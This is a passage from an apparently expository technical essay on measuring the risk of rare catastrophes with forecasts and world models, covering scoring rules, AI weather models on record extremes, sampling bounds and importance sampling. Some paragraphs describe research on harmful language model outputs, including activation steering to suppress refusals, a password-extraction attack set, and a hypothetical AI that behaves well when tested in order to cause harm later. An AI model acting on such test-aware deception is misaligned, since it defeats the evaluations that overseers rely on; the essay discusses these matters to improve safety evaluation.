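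The theorem concerns what happens as costs grow without bound, so it doesn't rule out scoring the probability of one named event. The expected Brier score for "a catastrophe on this trip" is lowest when the forecast equals the true probability. In the example above, the expected cost is 1 under P and 1.01 under M, so two distributions with different kinds of tail may lead to the same decisions. Brehmer and Strokorb note that users mostly care about less extreme quantities, such as a high quantile or CVaR, which scores handle better. The shortcut's error does raise the expected Brier score, but by so little that an evaluator would need a great many trips to detect it.

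### Threshold-weighted scores

A natural remedy is to score only the part of the forecast that matters. The threshold-weighted CRPS uses the same integral as CRPS but starts it at a chosen threshold u:

twCRPS(Q, x) = ∫ from u to ∞ of ( F_Q(z) − 1[x ≤ z] )² dz

*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the score with a normally distributed temperature forecast with mean 41 °C and standard deviation 1 °C, where the local record is 40 °C. If the day reaches 43 °C, the penalty depends on how much probability the forecast gave to values that high. If the day reaches only 38 °C, the score still penalizes the forecast for giving 84% probability to a new record. The score stays proper because the evaluator fixes the threshold before seeing the outcome.

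The weighted score ignores everything below the threshold, so evaluators need ordinary CRPS as well. Weighting also doesn't remove the square. With a threshold of 500,000 on the shortcut, the perfect forecast's expected penalty and the model's excess both fall by half, so the model still looks only 0.01% worse. Weighting helps mainly when errors about ordinary outcomes would otherwise outweigh errors about extreme ones. In *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) add that the Brehmer-Strokorb theorem also applies to weighted scores, and prove that combining a whole class of scores doesn't avoid it.

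### The forecaster's dilemma

If forecasters are judged only on the days when something extreme happened, their best strategy is to predict disaster every time. Lerch and colleagues named this problem the forecaster's dilemma in 2017. For example, if an evaluator looks only at trips on the shortcut that ended in catastrophe, a forecaster who gives a 50% chance of catastrophe on every trip has a log loss of 0.7, while the perfect forecaster, who always gives the true probability of 1 in 10,000, has a loss of 9.2.

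Selecting days by their outcome also penalises a perfect forecast of the average. Suppose each day's departure from the seasonal normal temperature is the sum of two normally distributed parts, a foreseeable one with a standard deviation of 4 degrees and an unforeseeable one with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. The best single-number forecast is the foreseeable part. On average, this forecast is 2 degrees too low on days that turn out 10 degrees above normal and 3 degrees too low on days that turn out 15 degrees above normal. The shortfall is proportional to how far above normal the day was.

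### Tail calibration

Allen and colleagues propose checking calibration in the tail directly instead of relying on a score. A forecast is calibrated if events happen as often as it predicts. For costs above a high threshold t, they ask for two things:

- *Occurrence.* The frequency of costs above t, divided by the average probability that the forecasts gave to them, should approach 1 as t rises.
- *Severity.* When a cost does exceed t, the size of the excess should look like a random draw from what the forecast predicted for such cases.

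Neither check is enough alone. A forecast that gives every extreme cost a thousandth of its true probability can still predict the relative sizes of those costs perfectly. Allen and colleagues describe a "misinformed" forecaster who knows the overall distribution of danger across days but not which days are dangerous. This forecaster's average probability is exactly right at every threshold, but the forecasts are usually too mild on the days when extreme costs occur, so they fail the severity check completely as the threshold rises.

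The occurrence check uses a ratio, so a small probability doesn't hide the error. The ratio is 1,000 on the shortcut and n on the test sequence. But the evaluator can estimate it only from catastrophes that have happened, and no dataset reaches the limit of ever higher thresholds. Calibration also doesn't show that a forecast is informative. A forecaster who gives 1 in 10,000 for every trip passes the occurrence check, even if half the trips are perfectly safe and a better forecaster could identify them.

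### Cyclones stronger than any in the training data

A learned weather model predicts the next state of the atmosphere from the current one, so it is a world model without actions. Most of these models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather that combines observations with a physical model.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested what happens when a model's training data contain no example of a disaster. They trained the weather model FourCastNet on data from 1979 to 2015. For a second version, they deleted every moment when sea-level pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Stronger cyclones have lower central pressure, so this removed nearly all cyclones of Category 3 and above. For a control version, they instead deleted the same number of moments at random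 but kept the strong storms. They trained five copies of each version and tested them on the 20 Category 5 cyclones of 2018 to 2023, whose pressure fell below 970 hectopascals.

The versions had similar errors for global weather, cyclone paths and weaker storms. On the Category 5 storms, the version trained without strong cyclones barely predicted pressures below 980 hPa, and when it started from a storm stronger than any in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, nearly all of the 255 forecasts from the full and control versions reached Category 5, while every forecast from the version trained without strong cyclones stayed above 980 hPa, with no sign that it was wrong.

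Sun and colleagues also trained models with strong cyclones removed from only one ocean basin. On Category 5 storms in that basin, these models did much better than the version with strong cyclones removed everywhere. For 3 of 13 storms in the western Pacific, the model trained without that basin's strong cyclones matched the full model. The improvement came from training on storms that work in the same way, not from examples of low pressure in themselves. Even the version without any strong cyclones was trained on many deep storms outside the tropics, which form and develop differently.

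### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They took the record heat, cold and wind for each grid cell and calendar month in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, then looked for cases that broke those records in 2018 and 2020. The year 2020 alone had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. They compared three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

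The learned models mostly had smaller errors than HRES over all land weather, but HRES was better on record-breaking cases at almost all lead times. The learned models predicted too few records and underestimated their intensity, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the previous record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

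However, the forecaster's dilemma would produce growing errors. All three learned models give a single forecast, and models trained to minimise squared error learn to predict the average of the possible futures. HRES is one simulated future, which can be as extreme as reality. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares HRES with the average of the physics-based ensemble from the same centre. On record-breaking cases, HRES was above that average more than 80% of the time and had a much lower error, even though both forecasts are physics-based.

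Zhang and colleagues anticipated part of this objection and repeated the comparison on cases where the forecast, rather than the observation, exceeded the record. HRES still did better. The effect of the reference data is harder to dismiss. When Van Velthoven and colleagues reran the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid, the learned models had lower errors than HRES on heat and cold records when measured against ERA5, but higher errors when measured against the centre's own operational analysis. HRES had lower errors on observed wind records with either reference, so that part of the original finding seems more reliable.

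*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) uses the same statistical method to convert each model's single forecasts into distributions, then scores those distributions. In most cases, the learned models carried more information about record-breaking weather than the physics-based ones. Because the method fits the distributions to the same data it scores them on, the scores measure potential performance, which a forecaster may not achieve on future records.

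### Ensembles of forecasts

Newer learned models produce an ensemble, a set of possible futures in which an outcome's frequency serves as its probability. According to Physics World, Zhang's team is now testing such models. Wessel and colleagues compared two of them, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, with the centre's physics-based ensemble on forecasts of heat over land in 2022. WeatherGen is the operational version of GenCast, and WeatherNext 2 is the operational name of FGN, which its developers train on CRPS.

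| Record-breaking heat | Physics-based ensemble | WeatherGen | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records hotter than every member of the ensemble | 39–45% | 11–21% | 9–17% |
| Observed frequency divided by forecast frequency | 1.48 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.97 |
| Improvement in Brier score, three days ahead | – | 21% | 24% |

Both learned models were close to calibrated on records, according to the occurrence check. So training on CRPS need not ruin a model's forecasts of extremes, at least for extremes as common as these, which number in the hundreds of thousands a year worldwide. A standard statistical correction improved the physics-based ensemble, cutting its share of completely missed records to 9–16%, but the learned models still did better on the tail-focused scores.

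The figures depend on which dataset is treated as the truth. Wessel and colleagues used the centre's operational analysis, to which the developers had tuned both learned models. That analysis contained 795,818 record cases in 2022 and ERA5 contained 622,799, but only 317,268 cases appeared in both. Most of the learned models' advantage disappeared when ERA5 was used instead. The advantage returned against data from 5,778 weather stations, but it was smaller than against the operational analysis. WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for station records by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours. About half of the station records were still hotter than every forecast in either learned ensemble.

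Van Velthoven and colleagues raised the threshold step by step beyond the record, measuring the distance in local standard deviations of the monthly maximum. They compared four learned ensembles with a physics-based one for 2022, mainly using ERA5 as the reference. For heat forecasts two days ahead, the learned models' threshold-weighted CRPS was 18–34% lower than the physics-based ensemble's at the record, and 55–62% lower at two standard deviations beyond it.

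Most of that second figure comes from days when no such heat occurred. The physics-based ensemble predicted heat that extreme about eight times as often as it happened, and the learned models gained by raising fewer false alarms. When such heat did occur, three of the four learned models had a higher penalty than the physics-based ensemble. There were only 28 of these cases, and neighbouring cells may have recorded the same heatwave, so they are weak evidence about either kind of model. For cold at the same depth, all four learned models did better than the ensemble on the extremes that occurred. A user who fears a missed catastrophe much more than a false alarm would be wrong to read the 55–62% as a gain in safety. Van Velthoven and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the contributions from days with and without the extreme separately.

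### 178 tropical cyclones

Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, compared three learned ensembles, GenCast, FGN and FourCastNet 3, with the physics-based ensemble on 178 cyclones that reached hurricane strength. They started each 15-day forecast 12 hours before the first recorded wind measurement, with about 50 members per model. To score a predicted track, they placed a narrow probability distribution around each member's predicted position, combined the distributions, and took the log loss at the storm's actual position.

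| Storms | Learned model | Share of storms on which it beat the physics-based ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–2023 | GenCast | 68% |
| 2021–2023 | FourCastNet 3 | 58% |
| 2025 | GenCast, operational version | 78% |
| 2025 | FGN | 90% |

These shares cover the 106 earlier and 41 later storms that enough members of every ensemble had predicted. In 2025 the learned models' advantage in CRPS was also larger around cyclones than over the whole globe, the opposite of what we would expect if they did well only on ordinary weather.

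GenCast and FGN were weakest at forecasting intensity. Both underestimated peak winds at short and medium lead times in 2025, while the physics-based ensemble's average bias stayed below 10%. FGN had better scores than GenCast around cyclones but about the same wind bias, so a model can score well there and still underestimate the winds that do the damage. Chalumeau and colleagues chose only storms already known to have become hurricanes, so their test can't show how often the models predict hurricanes that never form.

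### What reconciles the weather results

Much of the conflict arises because the studies tested different things. Zhang and colleagues tested single forecasts on cases selected by outcome, while the October 2026 studies tested forecast probabilities. The heat, cold and wind comparisons also counted days without an extreme. A model can assign a sensible probability to a record-breaking day even if its average forecast never breaks a record.

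This explanation does not account for the results of Sun and colleagues, because they compared their model with an otherwise identical one trained on strong storms, and only theirs failed. A new local record is often unlike earlier weather in that place but similar to weather elsewhere in the training data. GenCast and FGN also learned from decades of data that include Category 5 cyclones. Their success therefore shows that learned models can predict extremes that resemble something in their training data, perhaps from another region. When Sun and colleagues removed everything similar, their model failed, and its ordinary scores did not reveal the problem. That model, FourCastNet, is older and gives single forecasts, so the experiment is worth repeating with an ensemble model. Until then, the better guess is that learned models will miss a catastrophe if their training data contain nothing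 similar.

### Heat waves in a simulated climate

Real weather records are too short to check the probability of a once-in-a-millennium event. In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by treating a simple physics-based climate model as reality. They trained a learned model on 100 years of its output and compared the two on 50,000 simulated summers. The learned model got the frequency of week-long heat waves in France and the US Midwest wrong even for events that occur about once a decade.

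Although the learned model was bad at estimating how often rare heat waves occur, its short-term forecasts were good enough to improve estimates from a physics-based model. Lancelin and colleagues ran 400 copies of the physics-based model and used the learned model to judge which were heading towards a heat wave. They repeatedly duplicated those copies and dropped others, correcting the probabilities for this selection. The estimates were accurate for events as rare as once in 50,000 years, whereas 400 ordinary runs were reliable only up to about once in 50 years.

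Others run the same kind of search inside the learned model itself. In *Conditional Tropical Cyclogenesis Rates via Rare-Event Sampling in a Neural Weather Emulator*, Schreck, Chapman and colleagues (2026) estimated how often Atlantic disturbances become strong cyclones from 98 starting points, and the rates varied almost a thousandfold. Their estimates agreed with direct simulation to within a few per cent on average. Because the direct simulations used the same learned model, this agreement shows that the method estimates the model's own probabilities accurately, but not whether those probabilities match the real atmosphere.

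### Unusual events in video models

There is less evidence on models that generate images and video. *Trimming the Long-Tail of Visual World Modeling Evaluation* (2026) introduces a benchmark of physical interactions with tools. Regular scenarios pair a task with its usual tool, unconventional ones substitute another object that would also work, and impossible ones supply an object that can't do the job. In one setting the prompt describes the result, and in the other the model has to infer it. Models performed best on regular scenarios and worst on impossible ones, with unconventional ones in between. Image models often failed to show the right change in the object, and video models were also inconsistent from one moment to the next.

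These tests measure whether a model predicts the right outcome in an unusual situation. The shortcut involves an unusual outcome in an ordinary situation, and a model could do well on one and badly on the other. The dashcam experiments described earlier come closer to testing the second, since they count how often a driving model generates the collision that really happened. But all 100 recordings ended in a collision, so a model that always predicted a crash would have scored 100%. The braking test with the pedestrian dummy partly makes up for this because it also counted false alarms.

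## How much data it takes to see a rare catastrophe

Part of the problem is a lack of information, and a better distance or score can't reveal a catastrophe that has left no trace in the data. The shortcut's chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 per trip, so 1,000 trips all end safely with probability 0.9999^1,000, or about 90%. If the chance were 1 in 10 million, the same record would be almost certain. A clean record of 1,000 trips therefore gives an evaluator very little reason to prefer one figure to the other.

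### Telling two models apart

Suppose someone observes n independent trials and has to decide whether they came from P or Q. The *advantage* of a test is the probability that it outputs "P" when the source is P, minus the probability that it outputs "P" when the source is Q. If the total variation distance between P and Q is ε, no test has an advantage above nε.

To see why, we can pair each trial from P with one from Q so that their outcomes match as often as possible. The outcomes in each pair differ with probability ε, so the chance that any of n pairs differ is at most nε. If none differ, the test receives identical data and returns the same result for P and Q.

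For a set of 1,000 trips along the shortcut, the limit is 0.0999. The best test classifies the set as real if it contains a catastrophe and as model-generated otherwise. It classifies a real set as real 9.5% of the time and a model-generated set as real 0.01% of the time, so its advantage is about 0.095, and a neural network trained to tell the two apart could do no better.

Safe trips count in favour of the wrong model, as they did under log loss. By Bayes' rule, 10,000 safe trips multiply the odds in its favour by about 2.7, and a single catastrophe then divides them by 1,000. Nearly all the useful information therefore comes from the catastrophe, which means a loss of 1,000,000 if the trips are real.

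In the test sequence, a catastrophe with a loss of a million has a true probability of one in a million, so a million trials have only a 63% chance of including at least one.

### The rule of three

If a catastrophe has probability p, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to exp(−np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when np = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. Statisticians therefore use the *rule of three*: after n trials without an event, the 95% upper limit on its probability is about 3/n.

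| What the evaluator wants to show about the shortcut | Clean trips needed |
|---|---|
| Probability below 1 in 10,000, the true value | 30,000 |
| Probability below 1 in 100,000, the break-even point | 300,000 |
| Probability below 1 in 10 million, the modelled value | 30 million |

Confirming the model's figure takes 30 million clean trips, but an agent choosing between the two roads only needs to know whether the probability is below the break-even point. That takes 300,000 clean trips. The earlier maximum-likelihood bound required 8 million because it covered a whole class of models, while this test concerns one named event.

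Bounds that use only the range of possible costs do far worse. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, use Hoeffding's inequality to make this point. To estimate an average to within an error e, with a failure probability of δ, the inequality requires

n ≥ range² × ln(1/δ) / (2e²)

With a range of 1,000,000, an error of 10 and δ = 5%, this is 15 billion trips.

The rule of three applies only if no trip has ended in catastrophe, and a catastrophe can happen even on a road that is safe enough to take. If the true probability were 1 in 200,000, the shortcut would be worth taking, but there would be only a 22% chance that 300,000 trips all ended safely. After one catastrophe in n trips, the 95% upper limit on the probability rises to about 4.7/n, so the evaluator would need about 474,000 trips in total to get it below the break-even point.

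The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and that conditions, including the agent's policy, stay the same in deployment. Uesato and his co-authors imagine a carmaker for which one accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million faultless miles, so the car is worth deploying only if its failure probability is below 1 in 100 million per mile. Showing this with 95% confidence would take 300 million miles without an accident, and after 100 million the confidence would be only 63%. As of August 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven more than 200 million autonomous miles, using many versions of the company's software (*10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, 2026).

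### Searching for failures

Uesato and colleagues tested whether an evaluator could find failures faster by choosing the trials. They evaluated five trained agents for each of two tasks. In the first, the agent drove a simulated car around randomly generated tracks, and hitting a wall counted as a catastrophe. In the second, the agent controlled a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing from a random initial pose, and falling counted as a catastrophe.

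A well-trained agent fails too rarely for a search program to learn where to look for failures. The researchers therefore trained a network on failures from earlier in the agents' training, when they failed more often. The network estimated the probability of failure from each starting condition. The search drew 1,000 tracks or 10,000 poses at random, ran the agent on the one with the highest estimate, and repeated this until the agent failed.

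| Median across five agents | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find a failure, learned search | 5 | 33 |
| Time to find a failure, random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time to find a failure, learned search | 1.1 minutes | 6 minutes |

(The search times leave out training the network, which took 5 minutes for driving and 70 for the humanoid.)

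The humanoid agents had trained for a little under 300,000 episodes. At a failure rate of 1 in 110,000, a random test of about 30,000 episodes has a 76% chance of containing no failures, and even a test of 300,000 episodes has about a 7% chance. When the researchers used random testing to compare 50 versions of the humanoid agent, 36 had not failed by the end, so the test could not rank them. The version picked with the help of the learned network was more than three times as reliable as the one picked by random testing.

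The search depends on the final agent failing in ways that resemble the failures of its weaker versions. Rerunning the starting conditions that had caused failures in training was less reliable. For one humanoid agent, this method found no failures, although the agent still failed from other poses.

### Importance sampling

Finding a failure shows that it can happen but not how often it will. *Importance sampling* estimates the frequency by making the rare event common in the trials and then correcting for the change. The evaluator draws outcomes from a proposal distribution R instead of the true distribution P. Each catastrophe x gets the weight P(x)/R(x), every other outcome gets zero, and the evaluator averages the weights. The expected value of this average is the true probability of a catastrophe if R gives some probability to every catastrophe that is possible under P.

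Estimating the shortcut's probability with a relative standard error of 10% takes about a million ordinary trips, but only 100 trips drawn from a proposal in which half of all trips end in catastrophe.

But the weights contain P, so the evaluator has to know the true probability of each sampled outcome. If the evaluator takes the weights from the shortcut's world model, 100 trials give an estimate of 1 in 10 million with a standard error of 10%. That estimate is precise but wrong, because it measures the catastrophe's probability in the shortcut's model rather than its true probability. The cyclone estimates of Schreck and colleagues had the same limitation, since they measured the weather model's probabilities.

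A poor proposal can also produce a misleading estimate. Suppose that brake failure causes 1 in 10 of the shortcut's catastrophes and landslides cause the rest. An evaluator who has thought only of brakes makes them fail in half of all trials, but includes landslides in only 1 in a million. A hundred trials will almost certainly contain no landslide, so the estimate will be about 1 in 100,000, ten times too low, with a reported standard error of 10%. The method is still correct on average, because about one trial in a million would include a landslide and carry a weight of 90, but the evaluator would stop long before a landslide was likely to appear.

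In experiments by Uesato and colleagues, the evaluator knew how likely each starting condition was, and the only unknown was whether the agent would fail from it. Importance sampling estimated the failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% reliability, after 750 driving episodes instead of 11,000 and 15,000 humanoid episodes instead of 510,000.

### Rare outputs of language models

Importance sampling suits language models especially well because anyone with a model's weights can compute its exact probability for any given text. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used this in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* to estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a particular question.

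They first showed that a single answer says little. They put 313 harmful requests to five small open models and checked the answers with an automated judge:

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
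| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

(The single answers always used the most probable next word, while the 10,000 were random draws.)

They built the proposal by altering each model's internal activations to make it less likely to refuse. They sampled answers from this unsafe version, sometimes switching back to the original model partway through, and weighted each answer by the ratio of its probabilities under the original and unsafe versions. Estimates from 500 to 1,000 of these samples generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples, including for probabilities around 1 in 10,000. By the rule of three, 500 ordinary answers with no harmful ones would show only that the probability of a harmful answer was below 0.6%.

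The comparison can't confirm much smaller estimates. If the true probability is 1 in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that 10,000 ordinary samples contain no harmful answer, and the researchers left out requests whose samples contained none. One of their estimates for Phi-4 is 5 in a trillion, which is too small to check with any feasible number of ordinary samples.

They also found that an estimate for one request is a poor guide to similar requests. Phi-4's estimated probability of answering a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about 1 in a million, but for one of 25 paraphrases it was 19%. An evaluator therefore has to sample many requests, as well as many answers to each, and nobody can calculate the exact distribution of requests people will make.

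### Extrapolating from near misses

If no failure has occurred, an evaluator can look at how close the trials came to one. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and other rare extremes, describes how the tails of many distributions behave. In 2025 Jones and colleagues used it to forecast rare behaviour in language models. Each test input gets a continuous risk score, such as the probability that the model's answer is harmful, on a suitable scale. Let S(z) be the fraction of inputs that score above z. The method assumes that far enough into the tail

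ln S(z) ≈ az + b

and fits this line to the highest scores, usually the top ten. Extending the line gives the score that one input in a million or a billion will exceed.

Suppose that a danger score exceeds 1 on 1 trip in 10, 2 on 1 trip in 100 and 3 on 1 trip in 1,000, and that a catastrophe occurs when it exceeds 7. A line fitted to these rates predicts a catastrophe on 1 trip in 10 million, which matches the world model's figure for the shortcut. But if landslides take the score straight past 7 on 1 trip in 10,000, a test of 1,000 trips has about a 90% chance of including no landslide, in which case the evaluator will fit the same line.

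In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found errors in this direction on real data. They scored prompts marked as toxic in a collection of real chatbot conversations by the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. They also proved that two distributions can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence and Wasserstein distance and still differ by any amount in their worst scores, if the number of deployment inputs is large enough. Showing that the test inputs closely resemble deployment inputs by either measure therefore does not guarantee an accurate forecast.

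Their remedy is to train the model so that the forecast is more accurate. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large deployment set, forecast the deployment set's highest scores from the test set, and adjusted the model to reduce the error. In one experiment, a language model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were attacks optimised to extract it. A test set of 44 prompts would contain no such attack about 87% of the time. On passwords that the model had not trained on, the method cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold, whereas training directly to reduce leaks cut it less than 6-fold. In a grid world with rare traps, the two approaches cut the error by similar amounts, 14-fold and 15-fold.

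A model can also become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. When Schwarzer and Niekum trained without a safeguard, and with the same split throughout, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. In their main experiments they therefore used only adjustments that would lower a score, and the worst-case risk fell as well. Their method still needs sets of training inputs as large as those in deployment, and it works because developers can retrain the agent, which isn't possible with a natural hazard such as a landslide.

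### Estimates from a network's internals

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* explores whether an evaluator could estimate the probability of a catastrophe without finding any input that causes one. Suppose a catastrophe requires 20 internal features of a network to be active at once, and each is active on 1 input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to measure by sampling in practice.

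This estimate depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If one unusual kind of input activates all 20 features together and makes up 1 in a million inputs, the true probability is at least 1 in a million. An evaluator would have to find that connection between the features in the network's structure.

One of the center's methods treats the activations in each layer as Gaussian, calculates their mean and covariance layer by layer, and uses the last layer to estimate the probability of the catastrophe. Another method looks for independent features that together describe the activations. Both fit their approximations by minimising a KL divergence, and the researchers point out that this may favour features of ordinary behaviour over those that matter in the tail. A feature that tracks lethality could be very informative about catastrophes but almost useless for describing typical inputs.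 The researchers regard finding a better loss function as a major open problem.

The hoped-for advantage is greatest when an AI system behaves well in tests so that it can cause harm later. Testers might never find an input that exposes such a system. But the system would probably sometimes misjudge whether it was being tested, and an estimate of that small probability could distinguish it from a harmless one. The approach is still mostly a research programme, and it needs a reliable automatic detector of catastrophic actions, which the researchers say they don't know how to build.

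Wu and Hilton, two members of the project, compared two approaches to estimating how often random inputs would make a language model produce a particular rare output. One was importance sampling. The other was extrapolation from the distribution of the model's logits, the numbers from which it calculates its output probabilities. The center reports that its own methods had not outperformed importance sampling.

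### The Waymo World Model

Developers can now also simulate rare events on request. The Waymo World Model, introduced in February 2026, generates simulated camera and lidar data for Waymo's driving software. It builds on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, a general-purpose model trained on a very large collection of videos, so it can depict situations Waymo's cars have never encountered. Engineers can use a text prompt to add a tornado, an elephant or a flooded street, and can change the car's actions to see what would have happened.

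Such simulations can help to answer how the car would behave in a flood, but the risk also depends on how often floods occur:

P(crash in a flood) = P(flood) × P(crash | flood)

Suppose the simulations correctly show a crash on 1 in 100 flooded streets. If the car meets a flood on 1 trip in 100, the probability of such a crash is 1 in 10,000 per trip. If it meets one on 1 trip in 100,000, the probability is 1 in 10 million. The entire thousandfold error in the shortcut example could therefore come from getting the frequency of floods wrong, even if every simulated flood were realistic.

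An engineer's request for a simulated flood provides no information about how often floods happen. The training videos don't provide much either, since people often film things like tornadoes and elephants for being unusual. Waymo said in *Simulation City* (2021) that simulated conditions should be statistically representative of the real world.

Real driving can show how often an event happens if the event is not too rare. In 200 million miles, an event that happens once per million miles occurs about 200 times, enough to estimate its rate to within about 7%. An event that happens once per billion miles has an 82% chance of not occurring at all in those miles. Waymo has also driven tens of billions of miles in simulation. The simulated miles can show how its software handles an event, but they add no information about how often the event happens on real roads.

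Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) reports a related objection. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, objects to using simulated data both to build and to validate world models. Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of autonomous vehicles, asks, "You have AI talking to AI. Where's the ground truth?" Waymo replied that over 127 million real-world miles with riders and no human driver, its cars had ten times fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers have. This is good evidence about kinds of crash common enough to count, but much weaker evidence about a disaster expected once in a billion miles.

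Waabi, another developer, told Axios that its simulator scored 99.7% for realism, based on comparing how its vehicle drives in matched real and simulated tests. A high average score would not rule out an error like the one in the shortcut example, where trips in the model and in reality can be paired so that 99.99% of the pairs have the same outcome.

Driving software may also fail to handle a hazard that a world model can generate. In February Waymo showed a simulated suburban street under floodwater. In May it recalled 3,791 driving systems because the software might slow down and then drive into standing water on higher-speed roads (NHTSA, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway*, 2026). NHTSA does not discuss simulation in its letter, so the recall is not evidence that the world model was at fault.

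### When one mistake is final

Collecting 30,000 real trips along the shortcut would involve about three catastrophes on average. If a catastrophe ends everything, an agent can't learn from it.

One formulation of this problem from AI alignment research makes almost no use of probabilities. During training, the agent can ask a judge whether a given sequence of observations and actions is catastrophic, including sequences that nobody has experienced. Once the agent is deployed, it can't consult the judge, and a single catastrophic sequence counts as failure. In principle, the agent can prepare by searching every possible environment for one in which it would make a catastrophic decision, training on that case, and repeating until none remains. That search would take far too long, so a practical version replaces it with an adversary trained to find the agent's mistakes.

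The agent then needs to know only which situations are possible, not how often they occur. But the formulation assumes that some policy is safe whatever happens, and if the environment can do anything, some disasters will occur regardless of what the agent does. The judge therefore has to assess the agent's decisions as well as their results. In the shortcut example, the judge must decide whether a small risk of landslides makes the trip unacceptable, which again depends on the missing probability.

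Another approach is to let the agent ask for help, as Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, propose. At each step t, the agent faces a situation x_t and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Let μ_t be the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The agent tries to maximise the product

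μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

which is the probability of getting through all T steps. Its regret is the mentor's product minus its own. The agent never observes any μ_t, because in reality we see only whether a catastrophe happened and not how likely it was.

The usual standard for online learning is far too weak here, because the chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of the chances at each step. Ordinary guarantees require only that the average loss per step go to zero. Over a million steps, an average loss of 0.001 would normally be excellent. But if that loss is a 0.001 chance of catastrophe at each step, the probability of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about exp(−1,000). Plaut and his co-authors instead require the total regret to go to zero as the number of steps, T, grows, while the agent asks for help on a shrinking fraction of steps.

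To know when it can act alone, the agent has to transfer what it learned in one situation to another. Writing m(x) for the mentor's action in situation x, they assume that for some constant L

| μ_t(x, m(x)) − μ_t(x, m(x′)) | ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

so an action that the mentor took in a similar situation is almost as safe as the one it would take now. This resembles the Lipschitz conditions behind the Wasserstein bounds, and a ledge strains it in the same way. If copying an action from a centimetre away turns certain safety into a certain fall, L has to be at least 100 per metre. The agent doesn't need to know L, however, or the representation of situations in which the condition holds.

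Plaut and colleagues prove that, even with this assumption, an agent must in general either keep asking for help at a steady rate or face near-certain catastrophe in the worst case. The agent can do better if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes are recoverable. For example, the class can have a finite Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best learner. For such classes, they give an algorithm whose total regret and rate of asking for help both go to zero.

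The mentor supplies information that the agent can't safely collect itself, so the guarantee depends on what the mentor knows. If the mentor has made 1,000 safe trips along the shortcut and recommends it, an agent that follows this advice has no regret by this definition, even though it has a 63% chance of meeting the catastrophe within 10,000 trips.

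## Risk-sensitive control and safe reinforcement learning

To guard against catastrophes, a designer can give an agent an objective that puts extra weight on bad outcomes, or limit the harm it may risk. Both precautions work well if the agent knows the true probabilities. But an agent that plans in a world model calculates risk from the model's probabilities, which may be wrong about the catastrophe.

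### CVaR

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average cost over the worst fraction α of cases. Pariente and Indelman (2025), in *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies*, use the standard definition:

CVaR_α(X) = min over w of { w + E[ max(X − w, 0) ] / α }

The best w is the value at risk for the same α. The second term adds the average excess above w, scaled up so that the average covers only the worst cases.

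If an ordinary trip along the shortcut costs 0 and the safe road costs 10, then at α = 1% the best w for the shortcut is 0. Its CVaR is therefore its expected cost divided by 0.01, which is 10,000 in reality and 10 in the model. The first figure can be checked by considering a million real trips. The worst 1% is 10,000 trips, of which about 100 end in catastrophe and the rest cost nothing, so their average cost is 10,000.

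The model is still wrong by a factor of 1,000, but the absolute gap has grown from 99.9 to 9,990.

### Entropic risk

Entropic risk takes every outcome into account but weights costly ones exponentially:

(1/β) ln E[ exp(β × cost) ]

Entropic risk is a certainty equivalent, the sure cost that the agent would find as bad as the gamble. A higher β makes the agent more cautious. For very small β, entropic risk is close to the expected cost plus β/2 times the variance.

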